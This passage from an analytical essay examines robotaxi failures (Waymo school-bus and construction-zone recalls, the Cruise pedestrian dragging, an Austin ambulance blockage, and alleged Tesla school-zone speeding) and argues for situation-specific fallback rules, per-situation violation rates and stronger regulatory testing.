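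Hiring more staff would help, but the principle "ask when unsure" also lacked an instruction for when nobody answers in time. At a dark traffic light, the car should probably go ahead as it would at any four-way stop, or at least clear the junction, but at a school bus it should stay stopped. The principle therefore needs a separate fallback for each kind of question, and engineers can test it by making the simulated agent answer late, wrongly or not at all.

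Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Testing one car at a time in simulation would never produce this problem. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), safety engineer Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

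### Pulling over and staying put

A minimal risk condition is supposed to be a safe stop for a car that can't continue, but the safest place to stop depends on what has just happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

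The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. They found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman, although a camera showed her legs. Besides these failures of execution, the principle "After a collision, get out of the traffic" was too broad. It makes sense for a scraped door but is dangerous whenever the car hasn't reliably identified what it hit. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a crash like this one.

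Staying still can also cause problems. On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in Austin's nightlife district, and a stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, forcing it to take another route. The Texas Tribune reports that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it, and officials said it had no significant effect on patient care. The city had logged 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions.

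The video shows that the car was in the way, but not why. The software may not have recognised the ambulance, or may have recognised it and found no room to move. The car may also have been waiting for an answer from remote staff. Each cause would need a different fix, and investigators could identify the cause only from the car's log.

Together, the two cases suggest a more specific rule. After a collision that might involve a person, the car should stay still until someone has checked around and underneath it. In any other stop, it should make way for emergency vehicles if it can. A developer who learned only from Cruise might have cars blocking ambulances, while the lesson from Austin alone might bring back the pull-over that injured the pedestrian.

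### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's 2026 recall over construction zones also involved a badly ranked principle and probably a perception failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane and into active construction.

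In the recall report, Waymo explains that the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the system detects the closed lane but enters it anyway to avoid something else, perhaps a vehicle braking ahead. In the second, it mistakes the closed lane for an open one. Readers can't tell from the "and/or" how many of the cars made each mistake.

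Waymo fixed both problems. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them a more suitable priority over other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it may be in a construction zone, which is useful because the software doesn't have to confirm the zone first.

The Phoenix measures may also have been too narrow. The cars there had missed signs at closed ramps, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones from the next lane, so preventing the first mistake wouldn't necessarily prevent the second. After the May events Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, by which time it had begun to install the new software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

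Waymo was willing to narrow its operational design domain for construction zones but refused to narrow it for school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when it has documented proof that its cars are breaking traffic rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

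The case for pausing service during school runs was strongest before the November repair, when Waymo knew that its cars still had the fault. A pause would have been short and predictable, and it would have protected children who had no say in the matter. Waymo could argue that parents and commuters who lost the service would drive themselves, and that human drivers crash more, but the same argument would apply to freeways, where the company did stop.

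### Tesla robotaxis in school zones

The case against Tesla is at a much earlier stage. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and on 9 October it opened a file to evaluate the claim. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) describes the evidence as three videos from social media and four incidents in the agency's database. There were no reported crashes or injuries. The agency estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles.

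This is an allegation. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, so the deadline is about 21 January 2027. It will open a formal investigation only if it grants the petition. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* adds that videos from the service's launch in June 2025 also showed cars exceeding the posted limit.

If the cars did speed, the cause could be an outdated map, a flashing sign that the cameras missed, or a policy of keeping up with traffic. Tesla's driver-assistance system offers a "Mad Max" profile that ignores speed limits, but a human driver selects it and remains responsible. In a robotaxi, Tesla's software alone sets the speed.

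Engineers could separate these causes by sending a car through the same school zone several times. They would first run it alone with the sign flashing. If it slows down correctly, they would add human drivers driving 10 mph over the limit. A car that speeds only in the second run is probably matching the speed of traffic. If the car speeds even when alone, they could give the planner the correct limit directly. If it still speeds, the fault lies in the planner or its principles.

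### A good average and a repeated fault

Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR reports these figures in its story about the school-bus recall and adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. The figures come from Waymo's own analysis, but the difference is large enough that moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't reverse it.

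Other common statistics are weaker. The Texas Tribune compares 15,872 crashes in Travis County in 2024 with two that the city of Austin recorded for driverless cars, but it doesn't account for how far each group drove. Federal figures for the same year show more than two driverless-car crashes, although still fewer than two dozen. Claims about deaths are even harder to establish. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, and Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still have been roughly a 30% chance of no deaths over that distance.

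Even an accurate crash rate is a poor measure of a fault like the one with school buses, because most violations don't end in a crash. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars meets 6,000 stopped school buses a week, and the software wrongly drives past one in every 500. That makes 12 violations a week, or 432 in a 36-week school year. If a car hits a child in one of every 10,000 violations, the fleet will hit a child about every 23 years, and for most of that time the fault would not appear in the crash statistics. With 300,000 cars and the same software, the fleet would hit about four children a year.

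Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. According to NewsNation, the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025 by the time it had caught Waymo 19 times, which made Waymo's share about 0.3%. These totals can't show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than the average driver unless we also know their share of encounters with stopped buses. If that share was 0.1%, they did nearly three times as badly as the average driver, but if it was 1%, they did much better.

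But Waymo's violations are more likely to share a cause. The drivers who passed school buses did so for many reasons, such as looking at a phone, being in a hurry or not knowing the law, and correcting one driver doesn't change the others. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a bad ranking reaches all of them within days of an update and affects them wherever the same situation occurs. On a single day in May, seven cars entered the same kind of closed lane.

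This also changes the effect of a ticket. An Austin school police official told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after being ticketed, whereas Waymo paid its tickets and the violations continued. A fine affects a human driver's behaviour directly, but it changes a fleet's behaviour only if it leads to an engineering change, and the fine for passing a school bus is tiny for a company of Waymo's size. Once the company makes a change, it can reach every car within two weeks, as the November repair did, which is faster than any campaign aimed at human drivers.

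A good average is therefore a reason to keep driverless cars on the road, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unfixed. To find such faults, engineers need to count violations of each rule in each situation and divide by the number of times the cars were in that situation. Waymo's safety chief told a local television station that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, so the company presumably has the data to publish a violation rate for those encounters.

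### How authorities feed failures back

Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed police to send manufacturers notices of noncompliance. The notices aren't fines, but the company must pass each one to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars and can suspend them. For testing, the notices are mainly useful as a record, because a single notice may reflect bad luck, while ten for the same turn in three cities point to a fault in the software.

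The system is only a few months old, and the number of notices will be hard to interpret at first. A rise could mean that the cars are driving worse, that there are more of them, or that more officers have learned to use the form. Police also see only a small part of all driving. The Austin violations were discovered mainly because the buses had cameras.

The same law also addresses the blocked ambulance. Emergency officials can tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This adds a fleet-wide principle instead of relying on each car to recognise an emergency. It may do little for a car that is already stuck, and two minutes is how long the officer in Austin took to move the car by hand.

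Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017. From the end of May 2026, a state law requires companies to get authorisation before they carry passengers. They must certify in writing that their vehicles can comply with traffic law, and supply a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. Waymo could probably have signed such a statement in August 2025, since its cars could stop for school buses and usually did.

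Most federal feedback still comes after something has gone wrong. In the school-bus case, NHTSA began with a preliminary evaluation, then sent Waymo a letter of detailed questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The recall query came almost a year later. The NTSB, which can't order a recall, intends to issue safety recommendations when it finishes its own investigation.

NHTSA also plans to test "behavioral competencies". In 2017 guidance, the agency used this term for a system's ability to handle the traffic conditions it will regularly meet, including keeping in lane, obeying traffic law and responding to other vehicles and hazards. With such tests, the regulator could ask whether a car stops for a school bus, gives way to an ambulance or stays out of a closed lane, rather than whether a fleet is safe on average.

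A school-bus test that ends when the car stops would pass the software that Waymo recalled, because those cars stopped or slowed first and then moved off. The test has to continue until the bus folds its stop arm. It should include an ambulance approaching from behind and a bus that seems to be waiting for the car to move, since the waiting bus exposed the bad ranking. The company's remote staff should take part without knowing which requests belong to the test. NHTSA would also have to repeat the test, or require the company to repeat it, after every major software release, because Waymo's cars had used the "don't impede" principle without this problem until one update changed their predictions.
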